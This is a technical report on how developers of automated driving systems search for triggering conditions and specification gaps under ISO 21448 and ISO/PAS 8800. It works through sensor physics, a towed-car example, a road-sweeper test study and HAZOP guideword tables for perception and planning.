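# Finding triggering conditions before release in automated driving: methods for perception and planning systems

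## Triggering conditions and specification gaps

An automated driving system can behave dangerously even when every part of it works as designed. For example, a vehicle may stop suddenly on an open motorway even though its camera is clean, its computer runs without error and its brakes respond. Engineers call the circumstance that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition. They call the absence of unreasonable risk from this source safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The international standard on SOTIF is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called by its number, ISO 21448. It applies to driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking as well as to vehicles that drive themselves. Developers who follow it must search for triggering conditions before release, but they can largely choose their own methods.

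In a hypothetical case, an automated vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h behind a recovery truck that is towing a car by its raised rear wheels. The car rolls backwards on its front wheels, with its headlights facing the automated vehicle. In a variant, the car sits on a flat trailer with its tyres 0.75 m above the road. Human drivers occasionally see both arrangements and find neither remarkable.

Software may do worse. Suppose the perception network, which turns camera images into a list of objects, outputs a car facing the automated vehicle. If the planner, which chooses speed and path, predicts that other vehicles will move in the direction they face, it computes a head-on approach at 160 km/h and brakes as hard as it can, although the true gap is constant. Automated vehicles have hit towed trucks on real roads, but a hypothetical case lets us vary the cause, which is what matters here.

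### ISO's definitions

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, and a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone and everything in them. Several conditions that build up gradually can together count as a triggering condition. A condition is only a *potential* triggering condition until someone has shown that it can cause the reaction. Most conditions that desk analysis identifies before release have not yet been shown to do so.

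ISO treats direct misuse as a potential triggering condition because it can make the system misbehave. For example, a driver who switches on a motorway system in a town may cause the vehicle to miss a stop sign. If a driver falls asleep while supervising the system, ISO calls this indirect misuse and does not count it as a trigger, because it only removes the person who might have corrected the system. However, a condition that stops the vehicle from noticing the sleeping driver does count.

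A triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour only if the system has a weakness, which ISO calls a functional insufficiency. This weakness has two forms. An insufficiency of specification, or specification gap for short, is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete specification of following distance lets the vehicle drive too close to the one in front. Another is a road sign left out of the specification because it is so uncommon, so the system cannot process it. The other form, a performance insufficiency, is a limit of technical capability, such as sensor range, computing speed or actuator force.

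ISO's example of a triggering condition also involves a road sign. On a highway, an automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds". The trigger is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and the braking system has a performance insufficiency, such as low accuracy or misclassification. ISO rightly leaves the circumstance open. The sign alone is unlikely to be the trigger, since such a system passes thousands of signs without braking. Perhaps the sign stands just beyond a crest, or low sun strikes it. Likewise, "a towed car ahead" may be too coarse a description if the network handles towed cars by day and fails only when their headlights are on.

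ISO 26262, the older functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a program that departs from its design. It assumes that the intended function is safe, whereas ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned.

### From condition to harm

ISO describes a causal chain, which the towed car illustrates. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one component, here the perception network. The network then produces an output insufficiency, here a car with its heading reversed. That output, alone or together with faulty outputs from other components, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, here full braking on a clear road. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates.

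A hazard leads to harm only if someone is in a position to get hurt, such as a motorcyclist fifteen metres behind a braking vehicle, and the people involved fail to get the event under control. ISO counts both conditions as contributing factors, not as sources of the harm. An analyst looking for triggering conditions can therefore set the motorcyclist aside and ask only what makes the vehicle brake.

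Whether a weakness in one component is enough to cause hazardous behaviour depends on the architecture. A radar would measure a closing speed near zero between the automated vehicle and the towed car, which contradicts a head-on approach. If the planner uses the camera's heading and ignores the radar, the network's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If the planner compares the two, the vehicle brakes only when something else is also wrong, perhaps a fusion rule that discards the radar reading for objects classed as oncoming. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency. A team that studies each component separately could miss the combination.

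Combinations can also involve the driver. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs in this example only if one triggering condition produces a wrong trajectory, a separate one defeats the camera, and the driver is inattentive at that moment.

### The four scenario areas and Clause 7

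ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four areas in the standard's numbering: known and not hazardous (Area 1), known and hazardous (Area 2), unknown and hazardous (Area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (Area 4). The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3.

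The towed-car scenario starts in Area 3 if the system mishandles it and no one on the team has thought of it. It moves to Area 2 when the team discovers it through brainstorming, simulation or a chance encounter on a test drive, and to Area 1 after a redesign and a successful test. It may not stay in Area 1 if the network is retrained, because a retrained network is in effect a new system and may mishandle towed cars even if the old one didn't. If the system had always handled towed cars but no one had checked, the scenario would have started in Area 4. The company can't tell Area 3 scenarios from Area 4 ones, so ISO has a separate clause on evaluating the residual risk from unknown scenarios.

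Clause 7 governs the search for triggering conditions, which comes after hazard identification in Clause 6 and before design changes in Clause 8. ISO treats planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse under three separate headings. The typical causes listed in its introduction show why the first two need separate analyses. A decision algorithm may do something unexpected, or something at odds with what people expect of a vehicle, while a sensing system may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly or lack robustness against variations in sensor input and environment. For example, if a planner assumes that every car moves forward along its heading, it will be wrong about a car towed facing backwards even when the heading is correct, and this is a planning problem. If the car faces forward on its trailer but the system detects it as facing backwards, the problem is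 in sensing.

After listing potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, the team has to estimate whether the system's response to them is acceptable. An informative (non-binding) annex gives guidance on analysis methods, including STPA.

A perception network does not fit neatly under these headings, because it is not a planning algorithm and people would not ordinarily call it a sensor. ISO uses a model of sensing, planning and acting, so the network presumably belongs with sensing. But a team that took "sensors" to mean hardware could leave it out of both analyses.

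Okada and Gallina make a different criticism in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*. They read Clause 7 as centred on the ego vehicle (the one under analysis), covering that vehicle's functions and misuse by its users but not triggering conditions that arise from people outside it. In support, they discuss six accidents and incidents in Japan and the United States, two of which they think an analyst would understand better by starting from the road layout. The criticism seems fair for the guidance but doesn't apply to the definition, because a scene in ISO's sense already includes other road users and their manoeuvres. The way a tow-truck driver hitches a car can therefore be part of a triggering condition, though Clause 7 gives an analyst little help in thinking of it.

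### What there is to compare the system with

To find a specification gap, somebody has to hold the specification against something. With hand-written logic this is laborious but possible. Suppose a programmer estimates distance from the camera image by assuming a flat road and taking the lowest point of each object as the point where it touches the ground. For a camera at height *h* and an object at true distance *d* whose lowest point is at height *z*, the formula returns

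*d* × *h* / (*h* − *z*)

With the camera 1.5 m above the road and the trailered car's tyres 0.75 m above it, the calculated distance is twice the true one, so a car 20 m away is placed at 40 m. The error is serious, but a reviewer can find it by reading the code, where the assumption that *z* is zero is written down, and asking when a vehicle's tyres do not touch the road. Comparing the code with the requirements would not reveal the error if both omit trailers, because that comparison finds only disagreements. Even so, the rules are finite and readable, and a reviewer can ask what each one leaves out.

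A trained network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights rather than a written definition of, for example, a car. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels that people have attached to example images. Written requirements exist, but they do not directly determine this behaviour. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) derives requirements for a component that detects stop signs. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs the vehicle meets, how many camera frames each sign appears in, the vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking. The resulting requirements are to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and to place them within 1.2 metres of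 their true position.

These numbers are carefully chosen, but they don't specify what a stop sign looks like. The network learns that from the data. A detector can also meet an overall rate while failing on rare cases. If one vehicle image in a thousand showed a towed car, a detector that got all of those images wrong could still score 99.9%.

Even a numerical requirement can be ambiguous. Hawkins requires that, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". A developer could read this as allowing about one false detection in a hundred frames, or as allowing any false detection with a confidence below 99%.

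Reports from industry fit this picture. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly about work in the Swedish car industry. They describe documented requirements that no longer match a network's behavior after repeated retraining, and new abilities, such as predicting where an object will go, that teams assume but do not write down. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the study did not measure the mismatch in any system.

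The contrast is not absolute, because engineers often tune the thresholds in hand-written code on recorded data, and many planners now contain learned parts. The people who label images also work from written instructions, which a reviewer can read like any other document. One reason to review these instructions is that ISO's definition of a specification gap extends to derived requirements, including ones that "might not be designated" as the specification in many organisations, and labelling instructions arguably qualify.

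### Three kinds of gap

A learned component can lack proper instruction about a case in three ways. The names for them are working terms used in this report, not ISO terms.

An *omitted requirement* is a specification gap in which no written requirement covers the case. The developer of the towed-car system may have required perception to report the position, size and heading of all vehicles, but written nothing about a vehicle that another one carries or pulls. The planner may have a rule that a car facing the automated vehicle in its own lane is oncoming, with no exception for a towed car.

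A *labelling gap* occurs when the rules for annotating training data omit a case or are ambiguous, or when annotators apply them inconsistently. For example, the rules may not specify whether a car on a trailer is one object or two, or whether the heading of a car towed backwards is the direction its bonnet points or the direction it moves. Either answer is defensible, but if half the annotators choose one and half the other, the network trains on contradictory examples, and its output for the next towed car may depend on details no one intended to matter.

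A *training-data gap* remains even when the requirement and the labelling rules are correct. The system is required to recognise towed vehicles, and the instructions cover how to label them, but the dataset contains only eleven. In the rest of the data, cars with visible headlights and a front grille are almost always oncoming or parked, so the network has learned to treat them that way.

Only the omitted requirement applies fully to hand-written logic, which has no labels or training set. This affects the choice of method, because a technique that exposes missing rules in a planner may not detect inconsistent labels.

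All three gaps can produce the same symptom in a test, a car with its heading reversed, so an engineer has to check the development record to tell them apart. If no requirement mentions towed vehicles, the engineer has found a gap in the requirements and can stop there for the moment. If one does, the engineer can give the same twenty images to several annotators and see whether they agree. Counting the examples in the dataset is worthwhile only if they do. A case may have more than one gap, so the labels may still need correcting after the requirement is fixed.

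Whether a training-data gap counts as a specification gap is open to dispute, and authors tend to decide by habit more than by argument. Patel and colleagues list incomplete datasets among the limitations that can lead to performance insufficiencies. ISO's braking example supports the same classification, since it treats misclassification as a performance insufficiency. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) adopt a definition of network insufficiency as a property of the trained model. They distinguish limits caused by biased data, too little training or poor labels from limits inherent to neural networks, and regard the former as easier to repair. On this view, the requirement was correct and the network failed to meet it, so "performance insufficiency" is the natural term.

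Okada and Gallina use the other label, "insufficiency of specification". One of their six cases is an automated golf cart in Japan that hit an unattended bicycle in 2023. They give such an insufficiency as a possible cause, namely that the system could not recognise the bicycle or a part of it. They don't argue for the label, but it can be defended on the grounds that data play much the same role for a network as written rules do for code. If a developer's requirements for the dataset omit towed cars, there is a gap in a derived requirement, which ISO's note on derived requirements makes a gap in the specification.

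Whether a failure is a performance insufficiency or a specification gap seems to depend largely on where the omission happened. If the dataset requirement asked for two thousand towed cars and the network still errs after training on them, it has a performance insufficiency. If no one asked for any, the failure is probably better described as a specification gap. Real cases will often be less clear. For example, a requirement that the data be "representative of traffic" is satisfied by very few towed cars, because they are rare. The classification affects where engineers look for a fix. They examine the model or the sensor for a performance problem, but for a specification problem they review the requirements, where they may find other omissions of the same kind.

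### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 covers machine learning only briefly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. Its additions include a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise in an AI system, a method for deriving safety requirements for such systems, and a dataset life cycle that includes a safety analysis of the data. Hazard and risk analysis remain in the two older standards.

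For specification gaps, the most useful addition is probably the link between requirements and data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have to trace each AI safety requirement to its dataset requirements and back again. For example, a requirement to recognise towed vehicles would need a matching dataset requirement stating which towed vehicles the data must contain. If the dataset requirement is missing, developers can find the gap by tracing before training begins. Tracing can't reveal a safety requirement that nobody wrote. Hawkins quotes a rule that partly addresses this, although somebody must already have found the triggering condition: refined AI safety requirements must trace either to external safety requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios, or to triggering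 conditions and the causes of functional insufficiencies.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm illustrate the process with a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is specified to work, excludes ordinary roads. The triggering situation is an ordinary road that runs so close to a motorway that the system wrongly places the vehicle on the motorway and offers hands-free driving. Under ISO 26262, they put the case in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Under SOTIF, they assigned the same severity and controllability but called for a further assessment of the risk. One of the requirements they derive is that accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between wet and dry roads. They present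 the figures as a proof of concept, but the form of the requirement is instructive because it protects small groups of cases whose failures an overall rate would hide. It protects only the groups that someone has thought to name, so vehicles under tow, for example, would have to be listed explicitly.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in force as of early December 2026, and both are under revision. ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so far with the same scope. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It has dropped a plan to reissue the document as a two-part specification and now plans to replace it with a full international standard. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions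 and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Detailed requirements for machine learning are left to later parts. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two companion ISO reports begun on 2 June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

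## Deriving conditions from how sensors work

Engineers can look for triggering conditions by following a signal from its source into the software and asking at each step what in the environment could degrade it. The steps are much the same for every sensor. A source, such as the sensor's own laser or the sun, emits energy. The energy crosses the air, reflects off an object and reaches the receiver, which converts it into raw data such as an image or a set of points in space. Software then extracts features from the data, such as edges or clusters of points, and uses them to recognise the object.

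A LiDAR, for example, measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Leaves stuck to its cover can block outgoing pulses, and fog scatters them. A black car absorbs most of the light that reaches it, and its sloping bonnet reflects much of the rest away from the sensor. Low sun shines into the receiver and masks the echo. If the LiDAR records only five or six points on the car, the software may merge them with the crash barrier behind it. Each of these is a potential triggering condition with a known mechanism, so a test engineer can tell which quantity to vary.

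Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, divide the perception chain into a sensing stage, which ends with the raw data, and a recognition stage, which interprets that data. An error can start in either stage. Dense fog, for example, can degrade the image so much that the software cannot find the features it needs. In other cases the image is good, but the object is hard to recognise because it resembles its background or is partly hidden. They cite the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera system did not recognise a white lorry trailer against a bright sky, and attribute the failure to feature extraction, which is part of the recognition stage. Another analyst might blame the camera for recording too little contrast, so the boundary between the stages is partly a matter of judgement.

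Sensors and software tolerate a good deal of ordinary rain and dirt, so a degraded signal is not by itself a triggering condition. Xing and colleagues therefore assume the worst plausible value of each influence, consider how it would affect perception, and then consider how likely that value is.

### What degrades radar, LiDAR and cameras

Automotive radar emits radio waves about 4 mm long. The power that returns from an object is proportional to its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and falls with the fourth power of distance. Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the detection range by only 16%. Radar can also miss a weak target because something near it reflects more strongly. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) gives the example of a motorcycle riding beside a lorry. The lorry's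 echo is so strong that the motorcycle's echo sinks to the level of the noise. In another example, a vehicle climbs towards a crest and its radar points more directly at a metal sign beyond the crest than at the car below it.

The road reflects radar waves. The reflected waves travel slightly further than those that take the direct path, and at some distances the two cancel. If the radar and the reflecting part of the target are both half a metre above a smooth road, the longest of these distances, calculated from simple geometry, are about 128, 64 and 43 metres. The echo fades and returns as the gap closes, so a test at one fixed distance could easily miss the fading.

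For LiDAR, the association's severe cases include black cars and cars with mirror-like finishes, which reflect the pulse away from the sensor. Sunlight can saturate the detector or hide a weak echo in noise. Raindrops weaken the target's echo and also return small echoes of their own. In heavy rain, the drops' echoes may rise above the detection threshold while the target's falls below it, and the sensor then reports false points in front of an object it no longer detects.

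A camera emits no light, so it depends on the light available. Oncoming headlights or a low sun overexpose the image, fog removes contrast, and in the dark a nearby object blurs as it passes. The association also lists less obvious conditions. Some LED lamps flicker, which can interfere with reading a traffic light. Under sodium street lamps, a yellow lane line is hard to tell from a white one. The polished side of a tank lorry can produce a reflection that the software mistakes for a real object.

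Another catalogue, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), reviews the literature on all three sensors and sorts faults by root cause, whichever sensor they affect, into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. It matches the environmental group to the triggering conditions of ISO 21448 and treats hardware, calibration and software faults as matters for ISO 26262. The match is not exact, because the environmental group includes water that leaks into a sensor's housing and short-circuits the sensor, which would ordinarily count as a malfunction.

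Possenti and colleagues found much less research on radar than on cameras or LiDAR, so a developer who lists conditions from published work will probably find too few for radar. They also released 94 software routines that imitate the symptoms in recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar), which testers can use to look for failures.

The catalogue lists fog as a problem for both cameras and LiDAR, while radar works well in it. A planner that checks the camera against the LiDAR therefore gets less protection in fog than you would expect from the number of sensors.

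### A LiDAR in fog

The physics is most useful when it yields numbers. For a target that fills the laser beam, the power *P* that a LiDAR receives follows

*P* ∝ *ρ* × exp(−2*αR*) / *R*²

Here *ρ* is the share of light that the target reflects, *R* is its distance, and *α* describes how quickly the air weakens the beam. The factor of 2 appears because the light crosses the fog twice. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses an equation of the same form, with an extra factor for the angle at which the beam strikes the surface.

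Suppose a LiDAR can just detect a target of 10% reflectivity at 150 m in clear air, where *α* is close to zero. A 5% target returns half as much light, so its maximum detection range is shorter by a factor of √2, or about 106 m. In fog with *α* = 0.015 per metre, where a person can see roughly 200 m, the maximum range *R* in metres is the value at which *R* × exp(0.015*R*) equals 150 for the 10% target and 106 for the 5% target.

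| Target reflectivity | Range in clear air | Range in fog (*α* = 0.015 per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 m | 61 m |
| 5% | 106 m | 50 m |

A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 78 m to stop, covering 14 m before it starts to brake and 64 m while braking. It can stop for either target in clear air but for neither in the fog, where it would hit a stationary 5% target at about 66 km/h.

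Solving the same equation for *α* gives the fog density at which the detection range becomes too short. The range drops to 78 m for the 10% target when *α* reaches about 0.008 per metre, and for the 5% target when it reaches about 0.004. Between those values, fog is dangerous only in combination with the darker target. At *α* = 0.006, for example, the LiDAR detects the lighter target at 88 m, in time to stop, but detects the darker one only at 70 m, which is too late. A team that tested dark targets in clear air and light targets in this fog would miss the triggering condition, because the system would pass both tests.

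These figures are optimistic because they ignore the light that fog scatters back and count one detectable echo as success, although software usually needs several points to recognise an object. All of them also depend heavily on the assumed clear-air range of 150 m.

The short range can be called a performance insufficiency, because the sensor has reached a technical limit. If the specification allows 100 km/h in such fog, it also lacks a requirement that ties speed to visibility. With a detection range of 50 m, the vehicle would have to stay below about 78 km/h to stop in time. Comparing the detection range with the stopping distance can thus reveal a gap in the operational design domain or in a hand-written speed rule.

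### ISO 34502 and the Japanese framework

Two published frameworks turn this reasoning into a procedure. One is ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2022), which applies to motorways and similar roads with limited access. It describes part of its process as a more specific version of Clause 7 of ISO 21448, and an informative annex covers critical scenarios related to perception. The analyst starts from the scenarios a vehicle may meet and considers only the general physical limits of its sensors. The results hardly depend on how a company has built its system, so other companies or a regulator can reuse them.

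The Japanese framework is much more detailed. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association first sorts everything that might disturb perception by whether it lies in the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, or the object that the system has to recognise. It then divides each group until it reaches properties that a sensor responds to, such as colour, shape, material and movement. A separate list gives the ways each sensor can go wrong. The two lists form the rows and columns of a matrix, and marks in the cells show whether the effect is small, medium or great.

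To build a test, the analyst picks a column, such as the attenuation of a LiDAR signal, and describes it with a physical model like the one above. The analyst then lists the real-world factors that change the model's parameters, finds a feasible range for each, and combines the disturbance with a traffic situation such as a car cutting in. The association chose tyres as the fallen object for its tests of weak LiDAR echoes, although a survey by the motorway operator NEXCO Central Japan counted 25,400 fallen sheets and similar items of plastic or fabric, and 8,900 fallen car parts. It chose tyres because a vehicle can drive over a sheet with little effect. That reasoning makes sense for objects that the LiDAR misses, but an automated vehicle that brakes hard for a harmless sheet is also a hazard, and an analyst would have to look for it under another heading.

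The matrix keeps the number of tests manageable by grouping factors that act through the same mechanism in one column. The association lets one factor stand for the rest of its column if its range covers the most severe conditions in the operational design domain. This reasoning works for the sensor signal but is less convincing for a neural network. Smoke and fog can reduce contrast equally but produce images that look different, and a network trained on thousands of foggy images and no smoky ones may handle only the fog.

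When several factors affect one sensor, the analyst tests them together only if their mechanisms could amplify each other, as with fog and dark paint. For a vehicle with several sensors, the association pools the scenarios chosen for each sensor and runs the whole system through them. As described, this method would not produce cases where two unrelated conditions affect different sensors at the same time, such as low sun shining into the camera while a lorry's echo hides a motorcycle from the radar. An analyst would have to add such cases by hand. Under ISO 21448, the weakness behind them would be a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

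### The road-sweeper study

Xing and colleagues tested their method on a real vehicle, an automated road sweeper that their team at Tongji University had developed for parks and campuses. The sweeper had one front camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists and two LiDARs to detect kerbs and other obstacles, and it did not combine camera and LiDAR data. It was designed to operate during the day, in light rain and on well-lit nights.

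Their method uses two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of concepts, properties and relationships. The first describes triggering sources. It separates things the automated vehicle must react to, such as pedestrians and kerbs, from things it should ignore, such as leaves, and from weather and light, which alter the whole scene. Each source has properties that matter to a sensor, which for another vehicle include surface material, colour, apparent shape, speed and accessories. The second ontology describes the stages of perception and the qualities on which each depends, such as the intensity of a LiDAR echo, the contrast of an image or the visibility of a target's features. Relationships between sources allow for more complicated conditions, such as one object hiding or resembling another, a person carrying something, or rain coating a surface.

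A generation matrix lists the properties of one source along one side and the qualities of a perception stage along the other. In each cell, the analyst imagines the worst value of the property and records how strongly it would affect the quality. For instance, an obstacle made of extremely unreflective material gets the strongest negative mark for the intensity of the LiDAR echo and the weakest negative mark for the amount of signal. The analyst then uses these marks to write out conditions, considers the distance of the target, and rates each condition on separate four-level scales for probability and criticality. Because people fill in the cells, the result depends on what they know about the sensors.

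The team derived 87 conditions from seven sources and chose 20 that it considered typical. It combined these with two hazardous events from an earlier STPA of the sweeper: continuing towards an obstacle without steering around it, and continuing towards a pedestrian without braking. The team ran the tests on a campus road with real objects, after three control runs with ordinary pedestrians and obstacles.

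Fifteen of the 20 conditions led to unexpected behaviour, which was risky in eight cases. Two of the eight nearly ended in a collision, and the safety driver had to intervene. In one of these two, water droplets covered the front of the LiDAR. In the other six risky cases, the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian while the LiDAR reported a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive around the person instead of stopping and waiting as its designers had intended. The causes included strong sun behind the pedestrian, a pedestrian on a skateboard, one squatting at the roadside and one whose legs were behind traffic barrels. Of the other seven conditions that led to unexpected behaviour, five made the sweeper hesitate before braking for a pedestrian and two had no hazardous effect.

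In one of the six cases, the sweeper carried on as normal when fallen leaves partly covered its camera, because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working. The lack of a check looks like an omitted requirement rather than an optical problem, but the team found it by analysing how the camera physically works.

Sorting the published results by stage gives this picture:

| Stage affected | Conditions tested | Any unexpected behaviour | Risky behaviour |
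|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Recognition | 9 | 9 | 4 |

We can't conclude from these results that recognition is the weaker stage. A team that knew the vehicle well hand-picked the 20 conditions. All nine recognition-stage conditions concern the camera, whereas seven of the 11 sensing-stage conditions concern the LiDAR. Three of the four sensing-stage conditions that involved the camera had an effect. The table may therefore reflect one poor pedestrian detector more than any difference between stages. The gap also almost disappears if we count only risky behaviour.

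Speed probably matters as well. An unreflective carton had no effect on the sweeper, even though low reflectivity is a standard LiDAR problem. In the fog calculation, a dark target was dangerous only when its detection range fell below the stopping distance, and a slow sweeper can stop in a short distance. The same carton might be a triggering condition for a car on a motorway.

We also can't judge how good the method is from the rate of 15 in 20, because Xing and colleagues had no comparison group of conditions that experts had chosen without the method, and they did not look for triggering conditions outside the 87. The study shows that this kind of analysis can find real problems in a real vehicle, but not how many it misses.

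The paper also has inconsistencies that matter to anyone who reuses its data. The results list T20, an unreflective cloth covering the kerb, as the second near collision, but the text describes T19, a thin rod sticking out from a roadside structure. Both are LiDAR conditions in the sensing stage, so the table above stays the same either way. The text also refers to nine hazardous conditions where its figures add up to eight, and to collisions where the results record near collisions.

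### Where the physics stops

Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm "impractical" and instead assume that recognition depends on features such as texture, colour, shape and spatial relationships. From this assumption they derive possible triggering conditions such as pedestrians who squat or carry umbrellas. These are sensible guesses and some of them worked, but an experienced tester with a good list of scenario factors could have made them too. No equation predicts whether a detector will recognise a squatting person, because that depends largely on its training data.

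The other sources limit their scope in nearly the same way. ISO states that its scenario-based approach does not cover a machine-learning algorithm's limits in classifying objects the sensor has detected, and it leaves these to analyses that start from the system itself. Possenti and colleagues include software faults only when they occur before the neural network runs.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework goes further in what its camera matrix covers, which is feature extraction, classification, position estimation and tracking, with one column headed "Not in learning data". But the framework develops physical models for only three camera problems, and all three are losses of signal (hidden objects, loss of contrast and detail, and overexposure). The column on learning data prompts an analyst to ask whether the network has seen enough of something, but the framework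 gives no way to find out.

The method is therefore much better at finding performance insufficiencies than specification gaps in learned perception. It is very unlikely to find a labelling gap, because inconsistent annotation doesn't affect the light that reaches the camera. It can help find some training-data gaps. For example, if the physics predicts that wet snow will cover part of the lens, a developer can check whether the dataset contains such images and write a dataset requirement if it doesn't. The method doesn't help developers find missing cases that are unusual in meaning but easy to see.

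Hand-written code that converts a measurement into a distance or a speed contains a physical model, and an analyst can ask when that model is false. The analyst can't do this for code that decides how to respond to other traffic, because it contains no such model.

### What the method finds for the towed car

Following the chain for the car towed backwards gives several conditions worth testing. At night, the car's headlights shine straight into the camera, and the glare may hide the recovery truck and its lifting gear, so the image shows little more than two approaching lamps. In thick fog, the LiDAR may detect a black car too late. The radar may fail to separate the echoes of the truck and the car because they are close together and move at the same speed.

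In all of these cases the signal is weak, missing or mixed with another. But suppose the camera delivers a sharp picture of the car on a clear day, and the network still outputs a vehicle facing the wrong way. The analyst then has no degraded step in the sensing to investigate. The Japanese matrix might still help, because its rows for other vehicles include their orientation, unexpected shapes such as trailers, and loads that the system does not recognise as part of a vehicle. An analyst who reads these rows against the column on learning data could well think of a car towed backwards, though the idea would come from the list and not from the physics of the sensor.

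The car on the flat trailer is an easier case. The hand-written distance formula assumes that the lowest visible point of an object touches the road. Position estimation is a link in the chain, so an analyst who asks what could break its measuring principle should soon think of an object raised above the road. The planner's rule that a car moves in the direction it faces comes after the last link, so studying sensor physics will not lead an analyst to it.

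## Guidewords and checklists

Guidewords let an analyst start from a possible deviation and work back to its cause. The analyst takes a quantity that the system measures, computes or controls, asks how it could differ from what the designers intended, and then looks for a cause, which may lie in the optics, the network or the code. This works even when the sensor signal is good, whereas an analyst who follows the signal through the sensor would then have nothing to investigate.

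### How a HAZOP works

The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed to analyse flows through pipework. A team chooses a section of pipe and a parameter, such as flow or pressure, and combines the parameter with a short list of guidewords. For the cooling water of a reactor, "no flow" could result from a stopped pump or a closed valve, and would make the reactor overheat. "Reverse flow" is a less obvious deviation, which could occur if the reactor's contents run back down the pipe when the pump stops. The team records each deviation with its causes and consequences, then moves on to the next guideword.

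The same procedure works for a component that detects objects. In this example, a dash marks a combination with no obvious meaning.

| Parameter | No | More | Less | Part of | Reverse | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Misses a pedestrian | Reports one lorry as two | Reports five cyclists as three | Reports a tractor without its trailer | – | Reports a reflection as a car |
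| Class | Gives no class | Gives two classes at once | Reports an ambulance only as "vehicle" | – | – | Reports a pedestrian as a post |
| Position | Gives no position | Too far away | Too close | Gives direction but no distance | Left instead of right | In the wrong lane |
| Size | Gives no size | Too large | Too small | Leaves out an overhanging load | – | Swaps length and width |
| Motion | Reports a moving car as parked | Too fast | Too slow | Misses a sideways drift | Approaching instead of receding | Straight on instead of turning |

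Now take a hand-written rule: start a lane change when the nearest vehicle behind in the target lane is at least 40 m away.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Gap in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle behind | No | The sensors report none because a bend hides the lane | Treats a hidden lane as empty |
| Speed of that vehicle | More | It is 80 km/h faster than the automated vehicle | Ignores closing speed |
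| Distance to it | Less | Its driver accelerates just after the check | Checks only once |
| Lane change | Part of | The gap closes when the vehicle is halfway across | Gives no instruction to continue or return |
| Travel in the target lane | Reverse | A driver ahead is backing up to a missed exit | Looks only behind |
| Vehicle entering the gap | Other than | A car moves in from the lane beyond | Looks at one lane only |

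At a closing speed of 80 km/h, a 40 m gap closes in 1.8 seconds, so the second row describes a likely crash. An engineer can confirm every entry in the right-hand column by reading the rule. The detector's entries are only possibilities, because its weights contain no readable rule about tractors and trailers.

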